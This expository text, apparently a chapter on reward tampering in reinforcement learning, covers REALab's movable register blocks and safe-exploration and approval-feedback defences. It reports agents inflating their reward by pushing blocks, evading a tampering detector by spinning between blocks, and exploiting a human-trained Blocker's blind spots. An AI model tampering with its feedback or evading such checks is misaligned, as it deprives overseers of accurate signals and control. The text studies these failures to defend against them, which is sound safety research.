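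The reward function $r$ is used in training only if the designer chooses it as the feedback, and even then the agent sees it only after $c$ has been applied. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues hoped to clear up this point, among others, when they shared drafts of the two papers on LessWrong. In a CFMDP, the designers supply $\delta$, but the agent maximises the output of $c$, which is a different function once the agent can affect the channel. People often overlook this difference when they respond to a story about tampering by saying that the agent maximised the reward function it was given.

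The supervisor in this model always judges the real state of the world. If the agent deceives a human supervisor, $D$ is still the judgement the supervisor would have given without the deception, and $c$ accounts for the deception's whole effect. As in the no-free-lunch theorem, an agent can't learn anything if $c$ may be any function. REALab avoids that problem because it has one particular corruption function, which follows from the physics of the registers.

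### A register made of two blocks

The experiments use a register made of a base block and an offset block. The stored value is the offset block's position minus the base block's position. The platform writes a value by placing the offset block that far from the base block's original position, and reads it by measuring the current positions of both blocks.

Suppose the base block starts at position 0. The table shows what happens when the agent pushes each block ten units. The first three rows happen in sequence, and in the last two the agent has moved the base block.

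| Event | Reward written | Base block | Offset block | Reward read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent collects a small apple | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent collects another and pushes the offset block to 11 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Next step, nothing happens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent pushes the base block to −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent later collects a small apple | 1 | −10 | 1 | 11 |

Pushing the offset block pays only once, because the next write puts that block back in its place. Pushing the base block pays at every later step. Writing still uses the base's original position, so nothing ever corrects the error. If $e$ is how far the agent has just pushed the offset block and $b$ is how far the base block has moved from its original position, the register returns

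$$\tilde D = D + e - b$$

In the fourth row, $D = 0$, $e = 0$ and $b = -10$, which gives 10. The formula covers simple pushes, but the actual physics is more complicated because blocks can also tip, spin or fly across the room.

The two blocks differ for the same reason that bribing an examiner once differs from altering the marking scheme. For an agent that looks far ahead, the difference is enormous. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra reward of 10 at every step has a total discounted value of

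$$\frac{10}{1 - 0.99} = 1000$$

if the episode is long enough. An agent with a discount factor of zero gains exactly 10 whichever block it pushes, and it has no reason to spend several steps walking over to a register first.

### The Unlock Door task

The main task takes place in a large room with small apples, each worth a true reward of 1. A large apple worth 10 lies in another room behind a locked door, which the avatar can open by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples, step on the sensor and take the large apple last.

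This plan doesn't require touching the register blocks, but the avatar can reach them. An agent that has displaced the base block also has a reason to avoid the large apple. Collecting it gives 10 points but ends the episode, which stops the inflated readings.

Uesato and colleagues report each agent's true return and the share of its episodes with tampering. To detect tampering, they compare the value the provider wrote with the value the agent read, and count an episode as tampered with if the gap exceeds 10 at any point. In an undisturbed register the gap is zero apart from slight noise in the physics simulation, so the threshold is well above the noise. The pushes in the table above would not be counted, because their gap is exactly 10.

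The measure is crude in other ways too. It counts an agent that knocks a block over once on its way to an apple the same as one that displaces the base block on its first steps and benefits for the rest of the episode. It doesn't count an agent that adds 9 to its reward at every step. The gap also doesn't show what caused it, so the results must be compared with those of a baseline agent that has no use for the registers.

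### Results for standard and secure-reward agents

The standard agent in these experiments is based on R2D2, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network with memory instead of a table. Its feedback function is the true reward function, so the feedback provider always writes the correct number. A badly chosen reward therefore can't be the cause of any failure.

The baseline, which Uesato and colleagues call the non-embedded agent, receives the same true rewards directly rather than through a register. It moves around the same room with the same blocks but gains nothing by touching them.

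| Agent | Feedback in training | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | rewards through registers | 78% | 1.0 |
| Non-embedded | true rewards, directly | 6% | 14.8 |
| Offline imitation | expert's actions, directly | 8% | 14.0 |
| DAgger | expert's actions, directly | 8% | 14.0 |

The standard agent ended up tampering in 78 percent of episodes, usually by moving a single block to where it gave a high reading. It collected the equivalent of one small apple per episode. The non-embedded agent scored 14.8, equivalent to the large apple and about five small ones.

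The non-embedded agent still tampered in 6 percent of episodes by this measure. It never learned from the registers, so these cases must be side effects of other behavior, such as bumping into a block on the way to an apple. The background rate for this room is therefore roughly 6 percent, and an agent that tampers at or near that rate shows no sign of an incentive to tamper.

The standard agent's true return is low even for an agent that tampers in most episodes. Even if the tampered episodes contributed no true reward, the other 22 percent could have averaged at most about 4.5, less than a third of what the non-embedded agent earned. So the standard agent did the task poorly even when it didn't tamper, either because it had never learned to do it well or because it had stopped doing so.

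The agent did very well by its own measure, observing returns roughly 300 times as large as those in the non-embedded set-up. Rewards on that scale also make a neural network hard to train. Uesato and colleagues attribute the standard agents' unstable results to this, as their rate of tampering varied by 20 percent across three runs with different random seeds. The other agents' rates varied by less than 3 percent. The figures in the table are averages over only two such runs, although each trained agent was observed over 5,000 episodes, so the exact figure of 78 percent is not very reliable. However, the gap between 78 and 6 percent is too large for this variation to explain, and the true returns varied by less than one point between runs.

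Results were similar in the second task, Seek-Avoid, where the agent has to collect objects with a positive reward and avoid objects with a negative one. The standard agent tampered in 68 percent of episodes and had a mean true return of 1.6, while the non-embedded agent tampered in 1 percent and had a return of 14.1.

Uesato and colleagues trained the standard agent for 24 hours and the others for eight hours (about 100 million steps). They wanted to compare the behavior each training method eventually produces, not how quickly the agents learn it. The results therefore don't show how an agent would behave if its training stopped early, before it had learned what the blocks do.

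### Imitation learners and a shifted register

Imitation might avoid the problem, because an imitating agent isn't trying to obtain a high number, so a larger reading in its register does nothing for it. Uesato and colleagues tested two versions. In offline imitation, an expert controls the avatar during training while the agent learns to predict the expert's actions. The agent sees only situations the expert gets into, but its own mistakes later lead it into others. DAgger, the second version, addresses this by letting the agent choose 90 percent of the actions during training while still telling it what the expert would have done.

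When feedback bypassed the registers, DAgger and offline imitation did almost as well as the non-embedded agent. Their tampering rate was 8 percent, which is within the normal spread of the non-embedded agent's 6 percent. When the same feedback came through registers, DAgger's return fell to roughly half and offline imitation's to a quarter.

This was probably accidental rather than an attempt to get a better score. The provider encoded the expert's actions as whole numbers and wrote them to the register. During training, the agent's random movements often displaced a block in a way that added a constant to every reading for the rest of the episode. If 3 means "turn left" and 4 means "walk forward", a shift of one unit teaches the agent to walk forward whenever the expert would have turned left. A constant shift does much less harm to an agent that learns from ratings, because adding ten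 points to every action's rating doesn't change which action is rated highest.

Uesato and colleagues attribute most of the drop to this encoding and leave a proper study of imitation for later. The result shows that a corrupted channel can ruin an agent's performance even when the agent has no incentive to corrupt it. It provides very little evidence about whether imitation learners would tamper, for example by influencing the person they imitate, if doing so could make their task easier.

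### What a pass or a fail is worth

Kumar and colleagues propose REALab as a unit test. A unit test checks one small piece of a program under simple conditions. If the piece fails, something is wrong with it, but passing a single unit test is not enough reason to release the whole program.

Failure in REALab is informative because the environment is so easy. The standard agent ended up pushing blocks even though it had a correct reward function, plenty of training and a task that the same kind of agent could easily solve when its rewards were secure. An engineer who plans to use the same training method on a machine that can reach its reward channel would need a reason to expect a better outcome, such as a channel that is much harder to reach.

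Even a fail needs interpretation, though. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes agents that neglected their task for a tampering action even though the reward didn't favour neglecting it. The agents moved through small grid mazes and earned extra reward for relieving three simulated needs, such as the need to explore. The needs started at a fixed level, so relieving them could earn at most 0.75 points. Solving the maze was worth more than that, and the best plan was to press, once or twice, a button that reset the needs and then solve the maze. In one maze, the agents learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. Most of the agents with the button never learned a plan and kept choosing their actions almost at random.

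So frequent tampering and a low true return don't prove that tampering earned more observed reward than doing the task. An easy source of reward may instead have interfered with learning. In Unlock Door, observed returns were 300 times the normal size, so moving the blocks clearly did earn more. If the gap were smaller, a researcher would have to work out the best policy under the observed reward separately, as Metoyer did.

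Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the agent may never have come near a register, may lack the skill to use one, or may have passed thanks to a trick that works only in this room. For example, a designer who knows that no apple is worth more than 10 could discard every higher reading. That would stop the crudest tampering in Unlock Door, but it would be useless when nobody knows the highest reward an agent can earn without tampering.

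Each register carries a single number, so there are only a few, fairly simple ways to corrupt it, whereas an agent can influence a person who gives feedback through language, images and its general conduct. REALab's tasks can also be solved without touching the registers, so an agent can pass by staying away from them. A personal assistant, however, has to interact with the user whose satisfaction it is rated on. It would have to influence the user only in the ways its job requires, and REALab has no task of this kind.

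Measuring tampering also requires someone to specify how an intact register behaves, which is easy for two blocks in a simulator. One reader of the drafts on LessWrong was nervous about relying on a handwritten model of reliable feedback. This worry becomes more serious as the channel gets closer to a real person, because nobody can observe a person's unmanipulated preferences.

### Botworld and later test worlds

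Before REALab, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released Botworld, a toy world that also gives up the strict division between agent and environment. It was made for studying agents that can modify themselves. Botworld is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step according to fixed rules. Its robots run their programs on small simulated computers that are part of the grid, so a robot's program can be changed like other parts of the world.

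Botworld therefore embeds more of the agent in its environment than REALab does. In REALab, the agent's neural network and learning algorithm run outside the simulated room, and only the feedback is exposed to tampering. But Botworld's robots run on a very simple instruction language, and Botworld's rules make complex planning hard in practice, so it is better suited to thinking about decision problems than to training agents. REALab leaves out part of the problem, which lets researchers put an ordinary deep learning agent in the room and train it for millions of steps.

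MIRI published Botworld's code, but Kumar and colleagues described REALab as their internal platform, and DeepMind doesn't appear to have released it since. Nobody seems to have rebuilt the movable registers elsewhere either. The results for Unlock Door and Seek-Avoid therefore come from one team, and no one outside it has been able to repeat the runs or try other agents in the same rooms.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) also reports true and observed reward side by side, but in simpler worlds than REALab's, using several small grids and three simulated robots. In one grid, rocks normally cost the agent a point per step, but a switch changes the observed reward for them to plus ten. One robot, an arm, gets a one-time bonus of 50 from a hidden button if it stays in a small region for 15 consecutive frames.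 Agents trained with standard methods learned to exploit these flaws in the observed reward, much as the standard agent did in REALab.

In these worlds, the designers program each form of tampering as a switch or button with a fixed effect. This makes the experiments easy to run and check, but the agent can only find the forms of tampering that the designers included. REALab's blocks obey general physics, so the agent can tamper in ways the designers didn't foresee. When Uesato and colleagues penalised tampering that a trained detector recognised, the agent began spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time, a technique nobody had programmed.

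## How agents discover tampering and how safe exploration limits it

The agents in REALab learned by trial and error that moving a register block changes their reward, just as they learned that apples are worth collecting. So one way to prevent tampering is to control what an agent tries while it learns. This is called safe exploration, and most of the work on it concerns other dangers, such as a robot driving off a cliff. The methods differ in what they need from people and in what they guarantee, and researchers have tried only some of them on corrupted rewards.

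### From accident to habit

The route is easiest to see in Q-learning. After every step, the agent corrects $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the return from action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the observed reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\alpha$ sets how far a single experience moves the estimate.

Suppose an agent stands between an apple and a register block. It estimates that walking to the apple is worth 6 and walking into the block is worth 5, so it normally goes for the apple. Once in a while, exploration makes it walk into the block instead. The block shifts, and the register returns a reward of 30. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a best estimate of 6 in the next state, the estimate for walking into the block becomes

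$$5 + 0.1 \times (30 + 0.9 \times 6 - 5) = 8.04$$

This is now the highest estimate in that position, so the next time the agent is there, it will walk into the block even without a random action. The $\max$ term then passes some of that position's new value back to the positions before it, until the agent heads for the block from across the room.

An agent can unlearn an ordinary bad habit, because further exploration may turn up something better, but tampering can prevent this. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a room on the REALab pattern, with two apples in the open and a third behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The distance between two red blocks set the reward. They trained an R2D2 agent, the same type that had tampered in Unlock Door, and it learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible.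 This kept its reward high until the episode ended and the blocks were reset. Because the reading was stuck at its maximum, eating an apple no longer changed it, so the agent could no longer observe the reward for the behavior it was supposed to learn.

### How likely the accident is

Kumar and colleagues report that in some early layouts of REALab, they placed the registers so far from the apples that the agents did not explore enough to learn that tampering was possible. The researchers had to adjust the distance to get useful experiments.

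The more steps tampering takes, the less likely an agent is to discover it by chance, as a rough calculation shows. If an agent has five possible actions and picks one at random on a tenth of its steps, it has a 0.02 probability per step of taking any particular action it would not otherwise choose. Tampering that takes one such action will happen about once in 50 steps. If it takes three in a row, it will happen about once in 125,000 steps, and if it takes five, about once in 312 million, which is longer than most of the training runs in REALab. Tampering is more likely than this in actual rooms, because many different paths lead to a collision with the same block.

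An agent is more likely to discover tampering by chance if it chooses among high-level actions, such as instructions to another program that carries out a long series of small movements. If one instruction includes all five steps, the chance is again one in 50. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn that a complicated form of tampering may be only one choice away from otherwise good behaviour, even if it seems unlikely to a designer who thinks in terms of single movements.

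Whether an agent discovers tampering also depends on how closely its task is entangled with the reward channel. A robot that stacks boxes can do its whole job without affecting the person who rates it, but a personal assistant can't. While the assistant learns what the user likes, it will recommend some political articles, and some of these will be polarising, so it tries out ways of influencing the user in the ordinary course of its work. It also has to learn to predict how the user will react, and it can use those predictions to raise its ratings.

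Tampering also depends on whether the agent acts while it is still learning. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from previously recorded data, so it has little or no opportunity to influence the feedback. Kumar and colleagues expect most practical systems to alternate between collecting data and learning from it, which would restore that opportunity with each new round.

The last factor is the size and duration of the effect. Replacing a rating form with one that always returns the top mark yields far more reward than nudging the user into a better mood. Designers can guard against the replacement more easily because it is conspicuous, but any method that searches for high observed reward will also favor it more strongly. If the effect lasts, the agent can also learn more from a single accident, because it keeps receiving the inflated reward afterwards.

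Kumar and colleagues rank the agent's capability above all these factors, because a more capable agent finds ways to tamper more easily and recognises sooner that tampering increases its reward.

### Why a list of forbidden states is not enough

Rahtz and colleagues note that most methods of safe exploration rely on strong assumptions. Some require a list of all unsafe states in advance, and others require a program that computes whether a constraint has been violated, or an existing policy that is already safe. These requirements are reasonable for a hazard like a cliff, which a designer can mark on a map. They are much harder to meet for tampering, because a designer who could list every way of corrupting the reward channel could probably have closed most of them. The approaches below are meant to work without such a list.

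### Letting a person veto actions

The most direct approach is to have a person watch the agent and block catastrophic actions. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person check every proposed action before it took effect. If an action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. Once the Blocker did well on examples held out of its training, it took over from the person.

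Two of the researchers oversaw agents in this way for 4.5 hours in each of three Atari games, which they slowed down so that they could keep up. The catastrophes they chose were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

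A penalty without a veto did much worse. Agents that received large negative rewards for catastrophes, but were not blocked from causing them, never stopped. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. As the network kept learning, the probability it gave to a forbidden action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten, so the agent had to repeat the mistake from time to time to relearn that it was bad. A penalty for tampering has the further problem that it usually travels through the same channel as the reward. An agent that has pushed the register blocks far enough apart may never receive the penalty, whereas a veto doesn't depend on the register.

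Road Runner is the game that most resembles reward hacking, because reinforcement learners tend to exploit its scoring by dying at a certain moment. This sends them back to repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than on the harder second one. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of this exploit, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably allowed this because the position looked unlike most of its training images, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the rate by a factor of 20. An agent can get past the Blocker without understanding it. When a blocked action would earn a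 high reward, random exploration can find cases that the Blocker gets wrong, and successful tampering usually earns a very high reward.

The method also costs a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to see in training. In Pong, $0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120$ comes to about four and a half hours. But the agent attempted catastrophes often only because it was a beginner. Once it had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same number of examples from such an agent would take 110 days. Designers hope that tampering will be rare in just this way, and the rarer it is, the more expensive it becomes to train a Blocker against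 it.

Saunders and colleagues did not test their method on tampering, and they chose catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment. The method would probably work well in REALab, where a person could stop an agent that is about to push a register block. It is much less suited to a personal assistant that slowly changes its user's tastes, because there is no single message to block. The overseer of such an assistant may also be the person whose ratings it has reason to influence.

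More recent work in robotics tries to reduce the human labour. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that existing systems generally leave the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It gives these jobs to a second agent that learns alongside the first, and keeps human takeover as a backstop. If tampering is a concern, the second agent needs a protected training signal as well. The paper also describes an earlier method, RLIF, that turns the start of each human intervention into a negative reward. This gives a robot a reason to behave acceptably, but it could also give the robot a reason to hide bad behaviour from the operator.

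### Asking about imagined behaviour

A person can also judge dangerous behaviour that hasn't happened. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, which works in these steps:

1. The system learns a dynamics model, a neural network that predicts how the world will respond to an action.
2. It uses the dynamics model to invent sequences of behaviour and shows them to a person, who labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
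3. It trains a reward model to predict these labels, then invents new sequences to find the reward model's mistakes.
4. When the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned, the agent starts to act in the real world, using both models to plan.

The system asks the person about four kinds of behaviour: behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree, behaviour with a very high predicted reward, behaviour with a very low one, and behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far. The queries with high predicted reward matter most for reward hacking, because they show how an agent would exploit the reward model before it can do so.

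In one test, an agent had to reach a goal region on a flat map and avoid a trap. The first examples led up and to the right towards the goal, and the reward model wrongly predicted high reward past the goal in the same direction. The queries with the highest predicted reward therefore clustered in the upper right corner. The user corrected the mistake by labelling these queries neutral, which is a remedy for gaming rather than tampering.

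On the same map, ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. The competing methods, which could get feedback only on behaviour in the training environment, recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. But Reddy and colleagues had designed the task to favour learning from imagined behaviour. The agent started far from the trap in training, so the other methods rarely encountered the trap, and started close to it in the test. The researchers also wrote the dynamics model for this task by hand and simulated the user with a program that knew the correct labels. In a car-racing game, they trained the dynamics model on random driving. They acknowledge that random exploration may visit unsafe states, and argue that one model can then serve many later tasks. Relying on random exploration is a serious gap when the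 concern is tampering, because random movement is how an agent first runs into a register.

Rahtz and colleagues had people do the exploring. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each moving around the simulated rooms, with instructions to look at everything and avoid anything unsafe. This produced 15,000 recordings for training the dynamics model. For the reward model, a contractor watched short generated clips and drew a curve with the mouse to rate each moment between −1 and 1. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and fell below zero when it came near a danger. Rating 700 clips took another ten hours. The finished agent simulated 128 random futures of 100 steps each, carried out the first 50 actions of the best one, and then planned again.

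In one of the two kinds of room used to test ReQueST, the agent could fall off the edge of the floor. A standard agent learned to eat all three apples, but fell at least 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events, nearly all of them mistakes by the contractors, and its agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random.

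The other kind of room had the red register blocks, and touching them counted as unsafe. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task. It touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the first room, because the blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas. Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the procedure without the recordings in which contractors did something unsafe. The agent was about as safe as before, so it did not need examples of tampering to learn to avoid it.

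This is the most direct test of safe exploration against tampering, but the two agents differed in where their reward came from as well as in how they explored. The standard agent received its reward through the blocks. ReQueST received its reward from a model trained on curves that contractors drew outside the room, so moving the blocks could not raise that reward. In REALab, the agents whose rewards bypassed the registers also mostly left the registers alone, even though their exploration was unrestricted. The experiment therefore shows that the complete method avoids tampering in this room, but not how much safe exploration contributed.

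The method also needs some warning before things go wrong. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there is hardly any stage between holding the cup and dropping it. With the blocks, a contractor can show an approach that stops short of touching one. More importantly, people must be able to recognise the unsafe states. The contractors could see the blocks and had been told to mark them down. Rahtz and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for current tasks but possibly too strong for tampering, since future systems may find ways to tamper that people can't recognise.

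### Assuming the worst and deferring to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent that doesn't depend on anybody recognising danger. The agent considers the most probable worlds, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold $\beta$, such as 95 percent. It then finds each plan's lowest expected return across those worlds and follows the plan for which that return is highest.

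In Cohen's later thought experiment about the magic box, this can stop the agent from testing its camera with a piece of paper. With invented numbers for the average reward per step:

| Plan | If reward is the number on the box (probability 0.7) | If reward is what the camera sees (probability 0.3) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the camera alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
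| Hold up the paper, and keep it there if it works | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent compares the averages and holds up the paper, while the pessimistic agent compares the worst cases and leaves the camera alone, because the test would slightly reduce its reward in a world it still considers plausible. This protection depends on $\beta$ and on the agent's initial beliefs. If the agent gave the box explanation a probability of only 0.04, the camera explanation alone would account for more than 95 percent of the probability. The agent would then ignore the box explanation and hold up the paper.

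Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so it would learn little on its own. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one possible world and one possible mentor at random from its beliefs and estimates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action.

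They prove three things about this agent, assuming that the real world and the mentor's real policy are among the possibilities it considers. First, its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's in the long run. Second, the probability that it asks the mentor falls towards zero. The third, the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem, concerns events that have never happened. The designers first choose a class of events, defined by how complex they are, and give the agent a suitable list of possible worlds. For any event in the class, they can then set $\beta$ high enough that the agent will almost certainly never be the first to cause it, though the mentor may still cause it.

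If an event has never happened, an agent can have no evidence from experience against the possibility that rewards would collapse as soon as it did. An agent that is pessimistic enough will continue to consider that possibility and avoid the event.

The theorem suits tampering well because its guarantee can cover an event such as "the agent gains control of its own reward" even if the designers never thought of it. But the guarantee covers only events that have never happened before. If the mentor has once knocked the camera out of position, the guarantee no longer covers that event.

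A mentor also has an easier job than an overseer with a veto, because the mentor only has to act normally, while the overseer has to recognise sequences of actions that lead to disaster. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise such a sequence even if they could be trusted never to carry it out, because it is too complicated to carry out by accident.

The main drawback is that the agent's calculations are intractable in general, though Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the guarantees. They also cite an earlier study of the drawbacks of caution, in which Gaskett found that planning for the worst possible outcome, with nothing like $\beta$ to moderate it, did more harm than good. Their results are proofs about an idealised agent, so they don't show how a tractable version would behave near a real reward channel.

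### Choosing at random among good states

In their 2017 paper on corrupt rewards, Everitt and colleagues took almost the opposite approach. They let the agent see every state, then prevented it from always choosing the one with the highest observed reward. This method, called quantilisation, is based on an idea from Jessica Taylor. In its simplest form, the agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least some threshold $\tau$, goes there and stays.

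Suppose 31 out of 100 states show a reward of at least 0.7. One of them is corrupt and shows 1, but its true reward is 0. If no other state shows 1, an agent that maximises observed reward goes to the corrupt state and gets a true reward of 0. A quantilising agent picks uniformly at random from the 31 states, so it has a 1 in 31 chance of picking the corrupt one. Otherwise it gets a true reward of at least 0.7, so its average true reward is at least $0.7 \times 30/31$, or about 0.68.

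The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let $n_\tau$ be the number of states that reach the threshold and $q$ the largest possible number of corrupt states. In the worst case, all the corrupt states are on the list and worth nothing, while the others are worth exactly $\tau$. The best possible policy earns at most 1 per step, so in the long run

$$\text{regret per step} \;\le\; 1 - \tau\left(1 - \frac{q}{n_\tau}\right)$$

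A higher threshold makes the honest states on the list more valuable, but it also shortens the list, which makes the corrupt state more likely to be chosen. Everitt and colleagues keep their earlier assumption that high rewards are common, which limits how short the list can be. With 100 states and one of them corrupt, this gives:

| Threshold | States on the list (at least) | Chance of the corrupt state (at most) | Guaranteed average true reward |
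|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 2% | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 5% | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 20% | 0.76 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 50% | 0.49 |

For $n$ states, the best threshold is $1 - \sqrt{q/n}$, which gives a regret of at most $1 - (1 - \sqrt{q/n})^2$. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the bound is about 0.06 per step. Under the same assumptions, both Bayesian agents in that paper could have regret close to 1.

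Adding randomness helps only because a maximiser is drawn to corrupt states, such as a shower that shows the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues note that choosing at random would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random. Many ordinary learners already choose some of their actions at random, but this doesn't protect them. If one action leads to an honest state that shows 0.99 and nine actions lead to a corrupt state that shows 1, a random action leads to the corrupt state nine times out of ten. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states instead, so it ends up in the honest one half the time.

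Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles worth 0.1. Softmax, one of the agents they compared, is a version of Q-learning that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated value. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

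| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did far better with two or four goal tiles, and their results were close to the 0.60 and 0.72 that an even choice among the eligible tiles would give. With one goal tile, all three thresholds admit the same two tiles, so all three agents should have averaged about 0.45, but two of them did much worse. The agent that Everitt and colleagues ran seems to have differed from their definition in some way that matters when good states are few. The results also varied a lot from run to run, because an agent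 that picks the corrupt tile stays there. Similarly, the robot in the first example has a 1 in 31 chance of staying in the shower permanently.

Quantilisation is poorly suited to REALab-style tampering. The agent begins by visiting every state, so quantilisation does nothing to prevent it from tampering by accident. The bound also assumes that corruption is a fixed property of a few states. When an agent displaces the base block of a register, every later reading is wrong wherever the agent goes, so the number of corrupt states is no longer small. Everitt and colleagues list corruption that the agent can influence as an open question.

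Most agents also can't earn reward by standing still, so they have to choose among policies. Choosing at random among the policies with the highest observed reward isn't safe, because they may all get most of it from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a version that chooses among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states. But it must first estimate the value of every policy that always responds to a given state in the same way, and they say this is unsuitable for practical use. They also suggest that hijacking a reward channel may take a rare and deliberate sequence of actions, in which case few of the eligible policies would do it. That may be true of a well-protected computer, but in REALab an agent can tamper with its reward by walking into a block in almost any way.

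### When the agent can infer what it has never tried

An agent with a good model of its world may discover tampering without first doing it by accident. Saunders and colleagues mention that chemists know to avoid certain chemicals even if no human has ever been exposed to them, and they hope that agents which learn a model of the world could recognise catastrophic actions in the same way. But the same kind of inference can also show an agent that tampering would increase its reward. In REALab, the offset block changes position whenever the provider writes a new reward, and an agent can see this without touching anything. It can also learn from other objects that things move when pushed. Together, these facts suggest that pushing the block will change the reward.

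A Blocker stays in place after training, so an agent that knows tampering would raise its reward still has to get past it. But the agent in Road Runner found the Blocker's weak spot by luck over millions of frames, and an agent that knew what to look for could search much faster. A quantilising agent already knows which state shows the highest reward and does not choose it more often for that reason. It becomes less safe only if better knowledge adds more forms of tampering to the list it chooses from.

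Whether a ReQueST agent learns to tamper depends on how the reward model scores the behaviour that the agent imagines. If the model gives low scores for approaching the blocks, imagining a push doesn't make the push attractive. The agent might still find a form of tampering that no contractor has judged, and the reward model's score for it could be too high or too low. The pessimistic agent is the best protected in theory, because a plausible guess that tampering brings high reward can't outweigh a plausible world in which it doesn't, but nobody can run that agent in full.

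Restricting exploration helps least when designers do it only during training. The agent may behave perfectly for millions of steps just because it has never touched a register. If it keeps learning from observed reward after designers lift the restriction, a single accidental push of a register can start it tampering regularly.

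## Rewarding each step by a supervisor's judgement of its consequences

An agent that discovers tampering by accident keeps doing it because the inflated rewards more than make up for the effort of going to the register. Safe exploration tries to prevent the accidental discovery. Approval feedback removes the incentive to tamper without restricting exploration. A supervisor rates each action by its likely consequences, and the agent picks the action with the highest rating, ignoring any later ratings.

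### A rating that already includes the future

Uesato and colleagues define approval by the supervisor's preferences. If the supervisor prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$ in state $s$, then $\delta(s, a_1) > \delta(s, a_2)$. A step towards an apple receives high approval but no ordinary reward, because the agent hasn't collected anything yet. Value advice is similar but harder for the supervisor, who has to estimate the total discounted reward that will follow each action, not just say which action is better.

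The best policy under approval is simply

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \delta(s, a)$$

This is myopic optimisation, which an engineer can implement by replacing reward with approval in an ordinary learning algorithm and setting the discount factor to zero. Adding up later ratings would be a mistake even if tampering were impossible, because each rating already accounts for future consequences, so the apple would be counted again at every step towards it.

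Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with an apple three steps to its left and a register five steps to its right. The apple is worth 1. On the fifth step to the right, the agent pushes the register's base block, which adds 10 to that reading and to every later one. A supervisor would give 1 for each useful step and 0 for any other. If the episode is long, the two directions are worth:

| Feedback | Discount factor | Going left | Going right |
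|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.99 | 0.98 | 961 |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval | 0.99 | at most 100 | 961 |
| Approval | 0 | 1 | 0 |

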